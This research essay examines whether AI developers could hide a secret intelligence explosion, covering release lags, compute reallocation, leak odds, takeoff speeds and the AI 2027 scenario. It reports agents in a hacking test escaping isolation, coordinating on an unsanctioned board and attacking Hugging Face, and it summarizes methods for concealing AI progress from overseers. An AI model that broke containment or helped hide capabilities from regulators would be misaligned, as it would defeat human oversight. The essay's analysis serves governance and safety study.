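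| Weaknesses in encryption | The weaknesses and the methods | The public, but not the US government | Unknown for the weaknesses; the methods are still secret | That the weaknesses exist |
| Alpöge's work on four-dimensional spaces | The results | The public | Unknown | Nothing |

Both of the lags with dates are shorter than the lower end of Kokotajlo's range, although six weeks is only a minimum. They are also a biased sample, since a capability that a company is still hiding can't appear in the table. Solutions to famous mathematics problems are close to ideal for announcing, because they impress people, rarely frighten them, and often have proofs that anyone with a computer can check. A company might be much less eager to announce a model that could do its own researchers' jobs. The cases in the table show that developers can disclose a model quickly when they want to, but they are weaker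 evidence of what happens when a developer prefers to keep quiet.

### Measuring the gap between internal and public models

The best measurement so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to a good deal of private information about how the companies used AI. All four confirmed that these were their best models at the time. METR found that none was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented as of 19 May 2026.

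This is good evidence against a large hidden lead in early 2026, but two details weaken it. The evaluators examined the internal models in February and March and compared them with the public record in May, so a company could have been seven to fifteen weeks ahead when examined without being ahead of that record. The comparison also counted models as "publicly documented" even if most people could not use them. One such model, Mythos Preview, existed inside Anthropic at least six weeks before its April announcement, so it may well have been the model that Anthropic shared.

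The participants could redact parts of the report, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. All four stayed, which is mildly reassuring because a company with a large secret lead could have left or never joined.

Public benchmarks can't measure this gap because they cover only models that someone has been able to test, but they can help estimate how long a hidden capability would stay exclusive. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If a developer kept a capability to itself for six months before releasing it, and the four-month delay held, anyone could download something similar about ten months after the developer first had it. A secret that depends on nobody else making the same discovery would often last less than a year.

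### How a well-known company could cover its tracks

A developer could keep releasing products while hiding a much stronger model. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the developer could distil the strong model into a smaller, cheaper one and sell only that. It could also explain a delay by saying that the new model was cheating on its tests and needed more work. Neither would look unusual, since companies often distil their models and some models do cheat.

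The savings could be large. Suppose that OpenAI used 60% of its fleet at the end of 2025 to answer customers, and that a smaller model could give equally good answers with a third of the compute:

compute needed for customers: 60% ÷ 3 = 20% of the fleet

compute freed: 40% × 1.74 million H100e ≈ 700,000 H100e

Both inputs are made up, since outsiders don't know how the company divides its chips. But on these numbers OpenAI could move more compute into secret work than the 500,000 H100e that the covert Chinese project has in *AI 2040*, without building anything. To notice that a company had far more chips than its public models needed, outsiders would have to know how much compute each answer takes and how many answers the company gives, and the essay's author thinks that would be very hard to find out. Regulators face a similar difficulty, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*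 (2026) describes as circular, because they can't see which internal systems exist without information that companies would provide only if regulation forced them to.

### Why a developer might keep quiet

Kokotajlo's list of motives for secrecy included fear of public backlash, faster rivals and a forced halt. The essay adds fear of theft, because a hostile state that stole a model able to do AI research could quickly close the gap. Its author also thinks a company might fear nationalisation, or its government might press it to treat the work as a military secret.

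*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, some from the leading companies, about whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. Many expected companies to keep such models internal. Others expected public release, and some thought the decision would depend on government intervention or on differences between companies. The interviews took place before any of the 2026 cases in the table above.

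The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Researchers in ten interviews mentioned scarce compute. One estimated that $100,000 of compute might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries, in which case selling that compute to customers would be a poor use of it. On this argument, a company could keep its best model to itself because it had a better use for the chips, even if it didn't care about secrecy. Researchers in six interviews raised security, including the risk that outsiders would distil a released model.

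The Navier–Stokes episode shows why a company might fear its rivals. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year before a breakthrough on 15 August. By 1 September, OpenAI had heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. The rumour was wrong, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a different problem, about fluids without viscosity. But it prompted OpenAI to start its own effort, and four days later the company had a proof of the more famous Navier–Stokes result.

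Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones would make competitors race harder, but now thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can. The Navier–Stokes case counts somewhat against his newer view, since one inaccurate rumour led OpenAI to redirect thousands of agents. It also suggests that secrets don't last long between companies that hire from the same small field. OpenAI heard of the work within 17 days, while the public didn't learn of it until September. Once each side knew about the other, both published within days, Buckmaster and Alpöge in a hurry. Rivalry gives a company a reason to keep quiet while it is well ahead, but to publish as soon as it suspects that someone else is close.

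Telling the government has a drawback too, since it may ask a developer to stop its research. The *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their research on cryptography, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026). The companies appear to have continued. Leaders elsewhere may still conclude that keeping their research secret would avoid such requests.

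### What secrecy costs

The essay gives three reasons why AI companies have mostly built in public so far: some founders like releasing things, a famous product attracts good employees, and investors, who provide billions of dollars, care about users and revenue. Its author expects the first two reasons to weaken if AI systems take over much of the research, and finds the third more confusing.

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). It was spending about $21 billion a quarter and earning less than half of that from customers. If it hid what its models could do for nine months and kept losing money at the same rate, it would need about $33 billion from investors, lenders or its own reserves. It would also have to explain why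 its products were no longer improving as quickly as its rivals'.

The essay roughly guesses that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. OpenAI already spends more than $10 billion every quarter, so a company could raise the money if it had something to show investors. But showing them in private would mean more people knew, and it will work less well once a company's shares trade publicly. Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for stock-market listings, which could be the largest ever.

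In ten of the interviews, researchers expected this pressure to lead to public release. One, a startup founder, said, "Holding a model back is expensive." But several researchers thought that a laboratory funded by a large technology company's other profits would find it easier to keep models internal than a company that depends on selling access to them. Google could probably afford to keep a model secret for longer than OpenAI could.

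One reader who commented on the essay doubted that a secret lead would be worth much. If several companies are close together and cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones, each further gain brings in less money. If only one or two companies could gain such a lead, the reader thought, governments would know which ones to watch. The reader also considered the evidence so far to be mostly against secrecy. The author replied that if releases kept their present pace while the work behind them sped up, progress could feel smooth inside a company and sudden to everyone else.

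The reader is right about the record up to early 2026, and METR's comparison broadly supports this. The argument from competition is weaker, because a company can sell one model and hide another. Some of the interviewed researchers expected developers to sell weaker or restricted versions and keep the strongest system for themselves. Sales would then help pay for the hidden system. A developer six months ahead of its rivals would only need to sell a model slightly better than theirs, and outsiders could tell little from its revenue about how much it had held back.

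## Does automating AI research make secrecy easier?

A company that used AI systems to do its research could hide its progress more easily. Fewer people would need to know about the work, so fewer could leak it. The company might also speed up the work with chips it already had, in which case outsiders watching its data centres would see no change.

### How few people could know?

Suppose that everyone who knows about a secret project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any month, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one leak within six months is then:

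2,000 people: 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰⁰ > 99.9%

200 people: 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

20 people: 1 − 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 11%

The leak rate is invented, and it would probably be lower for the last 20 people because they would be the most loyal. Still, with these numbers, a company that replaced 90% of a large team with AI would be more likely than not to have its secret leak. To change that, it would have to replace about 99%.

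The essay on secret intelligence explosions argues that AI workers could keep a secret better than people can. It describes a hypothetical researcher on a secret North Korean military project who can't leave the site for years, takes frequent lie-detector tests, and suspects that news about other parts of the project is false. Treating thousands of scientists like this would be expensive and would ruin much of their work. The same controls cost very little when the workers are copies of a model, because a company can record everything a copy writes, question it for as long as it likes and erase its memory afterwards.

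The author then describes how a company might keep automated AI research secret. A few senior researchers would direct thousands of AI agents. The company would move junior staff to other projects, because a wave of departures would look suspicious. AI systems would monitor employees' computers and identify people who seemed likely to leak information. Each employee's AI assistant could release confidential information only when a task required it, so most people could work without seeing the whole project.

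Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and that loyal AI systems would remove this check. In one of its scenarios, a company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to follow ethical rules as well, but managers reject this because it would harm productivity. Companies can often conceal research results legally, so such a system would presumably help them do so. Forethought's argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

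The plan has several weak points. Staff who moved to other projects would know what they had stopped working on, and the engineers who run the computers would see which jobs used the chips. The essay suggests that a company could claim to be cutting staff to raise the average quality, as Elon Musk did at Twitter. That story might satisfy journalists, but former team members would be harder to convince. One reviewer also thought that AI companies respect their employees' wishes and change direction slowly. The author considered both points reasonable but gave them little weight, since senior leaders who wanted a small, AI-run team could probably set one up.

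The agents themselves may be a bigger threat to secrecy. The essay, written in 2025, counted it as an advantage that AI systems can't leave their workplace. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. If a company ran a secret project with thousands of agents, they could expose it by attacking someone else's computers. Closer monitoring would reduce the risk, but someone would have to read the monitoring reports and would then know about the project.

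Cutting staff to protect secrecy before AI can do nearly all of the research would also slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do, and assumes that doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. Under that assumption, a company that kept only 20 people while AI still needed human help with a fifth of the tasks would have thousands of agents waiting for those 20.

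### Using chips that are already there

Data centres take so long to build that a company whose research accelerated over six months would have to rely mainly on buildings it had begun long before. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the compute Google had at the time resulted from decisions he made in 2024, and that every company was short of compute. The construction behind an intelligence explosion could therefore happen in full view, years earlier, and look like the ordinary growth of a company that expected more customers.

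The same chips can answer customers' questions or run AI agents that do research. Outsiders learned of one large shift of this kind from OpenAI itself, which disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models that write code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites the figure as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research.

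Google also moves compute towards research. In Kantrowitz's *Sundar Pichai*, the chief executive says that Google's cloud business is always giving up some short-term revenue to free chips for frontier AI development. A company that moved more chips than usual would have longer queues of customers, but when the whole industry is short of compute, a longer queue is weak evidence that it has done so.

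A company can only do this until it runs out of chips to move. In the earlier example, OpenAI switched its customers to a smaller model and cut their share of the fleet from 60% to 20%. If research had been using the other 40%, its share could double to 80%. After that, the company would have to buy more chips or get more out of the ones it had.

### Would the research run short of compute?

Research needs compute for experiments, so if a company added 100,000 automated researchers without adding chips, most of them might end up waiting for results. The automated researchers also run on chips, which leaves fewer for their experiments.

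How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with this formula:

Y = (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is the compute used for experiments, and L is research labour by people or AI systems. The weight a sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and r sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert r to the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − r). If this elasticity is above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the scarcer of the two limits research output.

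Take a = 0.5 and start with one unit each of compute and labour, which gives one unit of output. Now keep compute fixed and raise labour 100-fold:

r = 0.5: Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30

r = −1: Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.98

If AI researchers can easily substitute for compute (r = 0.5), a company could multiply its research output by 30 without installing any chips, and its data centres would show no sign of it. If they substitute poorly (r = −1), output can never exceed twice its starting level, however many AI researchers the company adds. To exceed that limit, the company would need more compute, which eventually means new buildings that outsiders can find.

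Moving chips from customers weakens that protection. With r at −1, 100 times the labour and twice the compute together give:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 2 + 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 3.9

A company could therefore work almost four times as fast using only its existing fleet. In six months it would do research that used to take nearly two years. That would be a large secret lead, even if compute is a tight bottleneck. In that case, though, outsiders could at least use a map of data centres to set an upper limit on how fast the company could be moving.

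### What the companies' past choices show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so if compute can easily replace labour, the companies should have started using far more compute per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, well inside the range where labour could also replace compute.

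That estimate treats an hour on a chip as equally useful whatever the size of the leading models. But testing whether an idea works in a huge model may require an experiment at close to that size, and such experiments need more compute as models grow. So Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate that measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

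The table shows what the formula gives for several elasticities, with a = 0.5 and compute fixed.

| Elasticity | r | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first model) | 0.61 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.89 (first model, with a different compute price) | −0.12 | 2.9 | 7.3 | About 325 |
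| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 (close to the second model) | Minus infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row for 0.89 comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's own checks, in which they calculated the price of compute another way. That value is just inside the range where a bottleneck exists, yet output could still rise more than sevenfold. For secrecy, how much a bottleneck limits output therefore matters more than whether one exists.

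Neither estimate is strong. Both rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the salaries and guess which chips each company used. The second estimate has a more serious problem because they had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, which means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

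Cunningham and colleagues report Epoch AI's estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while 90% went to experiments. Research compute would then be nine times training compute, not one-third of it. The two figures may define training differently, but the gap shows how poorly outsiders know this ratio. Epoch AI's researchers found a similar split between final training runs and experiments at Chinese companies.

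The 90% figure shows that AI companies now use a great deal of compute for research, but researchers might manage with less, because companies run many experiments when chips are cheap relative to skilled people. A survey inside OpenAI doesn't settle whether they could. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep its coding agents for three months. In the formula, that would be a fair trade if the agents raised the team's effective labour by about 35% with r at 0.5, or by 75% with r at −1. Both gains are plausible, since technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

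### Could progress speed up with no new inputs?

Even with plenty of compute, automated researchers might not set off an intelligence explosion, because good ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Whitfill and Wu show that if labour can replace compute, an explosion also requires AI research to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. If labour can't replace compute, each discovery must make the next one so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

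Forethought's research on a software intelligence explosion, which would come from better methods alone, addresses the first of these requirements. Cunningham and colleagues cite the group's Eth and Davidson (2025) among studies of past progress in software and AI methods. These studies estimate that the gains from earlier discoveries were too weak to keep progress accelerating by themselves, so an explosion would also need the boost from AI systems that do research.

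Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong that push is. They ask when progress would accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or training compute. This is also the condition for an acceleration that leaves outsiders with nothing to see. Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Past data suggest that a 1% improvement in methods raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, and that a 1% increase in research effort improves methods by about 1%. To keep the acceleration going, each new point must therefore raise research productivity by more than:

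1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%

They then estimated the actual figure. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by the time of Claude Mythos Preview. Between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point

Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the true gain was probably even lower. On this evidence, AI companies still need more people and more chips to speed up, and outsiders can see at least some of that growth. But 9% is an average over a period in which the gain from each point was probably rising. The gain from the newest models could already be above that average, and several stronger models have come out since the paper was published in September.

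Compute could also limit progress at the training stage. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found pre-training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A company that stopped adding chips might therefore invent many improvements but gain little from them. It would need a larger fleet to turn its discoveries into a better model, which would help outsiders detect the work.

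Progress might also come in short bursts. AI systems are better at some parts of the work than others, and they do best where a computer can quickly check the answer. If they doubled the speed of a calculation that was running at half its maximum efficiency, they could not make it any more efficient. A short burst would be easier to hide than a long acceleration because the company would have to keep it secret for less time. It might also improve coding and mathematics without much effect on the economy, which would give the public less to notice.

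### How much of the research AI does now

Several developers published figures in 2026 on how much of their own research AI does, but they measured different things. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* describes an index that Anthropic built on a scale from Epoch AI. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. People and Claude did most of the rest together, so AI had a part in more than 90% of the work.

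| Developer | What it measured | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI | Two- to four-hour research tasks that agents finish alone | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI | Four- to eight-hour research tasks that agents finish alone | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Google | Code changes that need a person to steer or contribute | No earlier figure | About 88% (October) |

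The first three rows show a steep trend, but the success rates are still far from what a secret project of 20 people would need. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, 35% of attempts to launch one, and 25% of attempts to write the code that serves models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents also struggle to plan experiments and exercise research judgement. Their work can look finished but contain errors that take people a long time to fix. A company that replaced most of its researchers today would lose many of the people who catch those errors.

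More code is also weak evidence of faster research. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody has shown that its models improved eight times as fast. AI agents can use a lot of compute. At OpenAI's public prices, the top tenth of its researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth of agents a day in October, more than double the September figure. If that growth continued, the compute needed to run the agents could itself become a reason to take chips away from customers.

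Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a model safety report published in October, finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but finds no significant end-to-end acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives the 88% figure and reports that Google's internal index of capability had risen steadily. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. Pichai said the same month that the industry was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

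Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, sounded more impressed in late November. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he credited self-improvement with driving the recent leap in Google's models and said that people would keep overseeing the process. But Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he said in the same interview that there had been no sudden change, and that much of the improvement came from investments and bets Google had made six or seven months earlier.

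Both accounts could be accurate. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more research effort each year to keep improving at the same rate, so AI could be doing a lot of the work while the trend stays straight. The two statements also had different audiences. A company writing a safety report has reason to be cautious about claiming an acceleration, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking soon after Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars in market value in one day over its AI spending.

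If a research gain takes six or seven months to reach a product, as he described, customers who judged Google by its products would not notice an acceleration until at least half a year after it began. Google's staff could see it much earlier, in the results of their experiments.

To detect the automation of AI research earlier, outsiders would need figures that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for research, although this is one of the best clues to whether AI is taking over the research. OpenAI argues that governments should require AI laboratories to track and publish such indicators.

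## What would the public see beforehand in a slow takeoff and in a fast one?

Outsiders who can't see the companies' private figures can still follow products, prices, test scores, job statistics and construction sites. How much warning these give depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. If that takes several years, the public will see much of the change as it happens. If it takes a few months, most of the visible evidence will appear either too early to mean much or too late to act on.

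### Two ways to measure a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The forum essay *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains that Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He thought a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate. Forecasters now mostly debate whether takeoff would take months or years, so Bostrom would class nearly everything they call slow or fast as moderate.

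Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, proposed a test in 2018 based on the world economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output normally grows by around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. The test asks for much more:

doubling in four years: 2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 19% growth a year

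doubling in one year: 100% growth a year

Christiano reasoned that very powerful AI will arrive before incredibly powerful AI, probably by some years. The weaker systems might push economic growth to 50% a year before the stronger ones push it past 100%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long rejected this picture and expects growth to stay near 5% a year until a sudden disaster. The two disagree most about the period before the most powerful systems exist. If Christiano was right in 2018, the public will already be living in a transformed economy by the time those systems arrive, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, ordinary life will carry on while somebody gains a decisive advantage.

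Bostrom's and Christiano's measures can give different results for the same takeoff, because an AI system raises output only when people use it. Suppose a company took three years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence and kept every system to itself. The takeoff would last three years by Bostrom's measure. But world output would hardly change until the company acted, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test and for everyone outside the company.

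*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that many people use "slow" to mean "smooth". A smooth takeoff could finish sooner than an abrupt one, because developers could use weak but useful systems to help build the next ones.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies takeoff speeds, built a model in 2023 that measured something else again: the time between AI that can automate 20% of tasks and AI that can automate all of them. The 20% starting point is arbitrary. The model centres on effective compute, which means compute adjusted for improvements in methods, and it counts progress in factors of ten:

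years = factors of ten needed ÷ factors of ten gained each year

median case: 3.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3 years

aggressive case: 1 ÷ 2 = 6 months

conservative case: 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 years

In Davidson's median case, the public would have three years to watch AI take on more tasks after it was already doing a fifth of them. In the aggressive case, the public would have about as long as companies now take to prepare a product for launch.

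### When each signal reaches outsiders

Construction and chip orders would have to come before a six-month takeoff, because most data centres begun at its start would not open until it was over, and most chips ordered during it would arrive too late to matter.

Products appear after the release lag. Prices fall when a developer sells a smaller version of a model or a rival catches up. Publicly traded companies report their revenue once a quarter. Jobs change later still, because an employer has to buy a system, find out what it can do and reorganise the work before it needs fewer people.

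Benchmark scores can reach the public weeks after a lab's staff start using a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR publishes a score only once the model is public, that each evaluation takes at least a week or two, and that it does not measure every model. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, the month after Anthropic announced it. By then Anthropic's staff had had access to the model for more than ten weeks.

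| Signal | What sets its timing | In a slow takeoff | In a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 18 to 30 months of building | Before and during | Before |
| Chip orders | Buyers order well ahead; makers report quarterly | Before and during | Before |
| Benchmark scores | Most testers wait for a release | During | Before for older models, after for the decisive ones |
| Products | The release lag | During | Late, or after |
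| Prices | Cheaper versions and competition | During | After |
| Revenue | Sales, then quarterly accounts | During | After |
| Jobs | Employers' decisions, then official statistics | During, mostly towards the end | After |
| World output | Wide use across the economy | During, mostly towards the end | After |

The table describes what happens if nobody deliberately informs the public. A developer could announce a breakthrough the same day, or a whistleblower could reveal it.

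In a fast takeoff, the signals that come before the change reveal the least about AI's capabilities. Construction and chip orders show only how much computing a company will be able to do. New products and changes in jobs would show what AI can do, but they come last.

### How much a delay hides

A release lag of six months sounds like a fixed amount of secrecy, but what it hides depends on how fast capability grows in the meantime. If capability doubles at regular intervals, then:

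doublings hidden = release lag ÷ doubling time

factor hidden = 2^(release lag ÷ doubling time)

With a six-month lag, the developer's best model is about 1.8 times as capable as the best one the public knows about if capability doubles every seven months, 2.8 times if it doubles every four months, and 64 times if it doubles every month.

To put a present-day number into the formula, we need a quantity that doubles, and the usual choice is METR's time horizon. METR times human experts on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works.

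METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks. The time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR added much longer tasks in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, a six-month lag hides a roughly fourfold increase.

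| Release lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months (METR's rate since 2024) | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 | 64 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8 | 512 |

The top row is close to the minimum lag for Mythos Preview. At the recent rate, six weeks of secrecy hid a factor of about 1.4, little more than the usual difference between releases. Faster progress would increase the hidden factor even if companies became no more secretive.

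The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant during the lag. If the first doubling took three months and each later one took two-thirds as long as the one before, a six-month lag would hide a factor of almost 7 instead of 4.

It is less certain how much a factor of four means in practice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Beyond 30 minutes, equal multiples were closer to equal steps in difficulty, so multiples are more meaningful for today's models. But there is little evidence about long tasks. Only 31 tasks in METR's January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

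The doubling time itself looks more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so the uncertainty around one published model is about as wide as the fourfold lead that a six-month lag would hide. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes some of that uncertainty, but outsiders can't do this while one of the models is secret.

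### *AI 2027* as a fast case

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month and specifies who knows what at each stage.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain has | What the public can see | Who else knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-0, and the largest data centres ever built under way | Agent-0 and the construction | Chinese spies already inside the company |
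| Late 2026 | Agent-1, after months of internal use | Agent-1, a version ten times cheaper, a stock market up 30%, a protest of 10,000 people | The Defense Department, as a customer |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, which triples the pace of progress in methods | No new model | A few dozen US officials and the spies |
| March to May 2027 | Agent-3, which codes better than any person | No new model | The president, who has seen an early version |
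| June 2027 | Hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3 doing most of the research | No new model | US officials, but not allies |
| July 2027 | The same | Agent-3-mini, and an announcement that OpenBrain has AGI | US officials |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any person | Agent-3-mini | US officials, and close allies with limited access to Agent-3 |

OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 partly because it is dangerous and partly because the company would rather use it for research. For six months the public has nothing better than Agent-1. Meanwhile, the scenario has methods improving at three times the normal pace from January, four times from March and ten times by June. Treating each pace as constant until the next one begins:

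(2 months × 3) + (3 months × 4) + (1 month × 10) = 28 months

In the story, the public hears nothing for half a year while methods advance by more than two years of ordinary progress. When the public learns that something has happened, it gets a cheaper and weaker model than the one doing the research, and people still can't agree on what it means.

Foreign governments also learn little unless they have spies. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external release as deployment, so the British see nothing. China steals Agent-2 in February, the same month that OpenBrain formally presents it to the American government.

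The scenario shows what a fast takeoff could look like, but it isn't evidence that one will happen. The group wrote that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower. In the story, superintelligence arrives in December, nine months after the superhuman coder in March. At one-fifth the speed, that would take almost four years, and OpenBrain could not keep Agent-2 unreleased for most of that time without rivals surpassing the model. Rivals in the story need only six months to come close to what OpenBrain had in January.

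In July 2025, the group moved its median date back by about a year and a half. In November 2026, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, its forecasters all said that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They estimated that the real acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously put his median around 2030.

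### An acceleration that outsiders barely saw

The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of a single report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

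*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), describes which evidence showed that AI progress had sped up. From the public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Adding the unreleased models ruled out that explanation. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

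METR was also confident that Anthropic had not started scaling up its training compute any faster. An outsider tracking the company's data centres would therefore have seen no sign of the change, and one tracking its products would have seen only an ambiguous sign. The most useful evidence was available only to Anthropic and the outsiders it gave access to.

The public still can't examine most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the material the researchers found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, even to people who had seen it all. But Anthropic had given some warning about six weeks earlier, when its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

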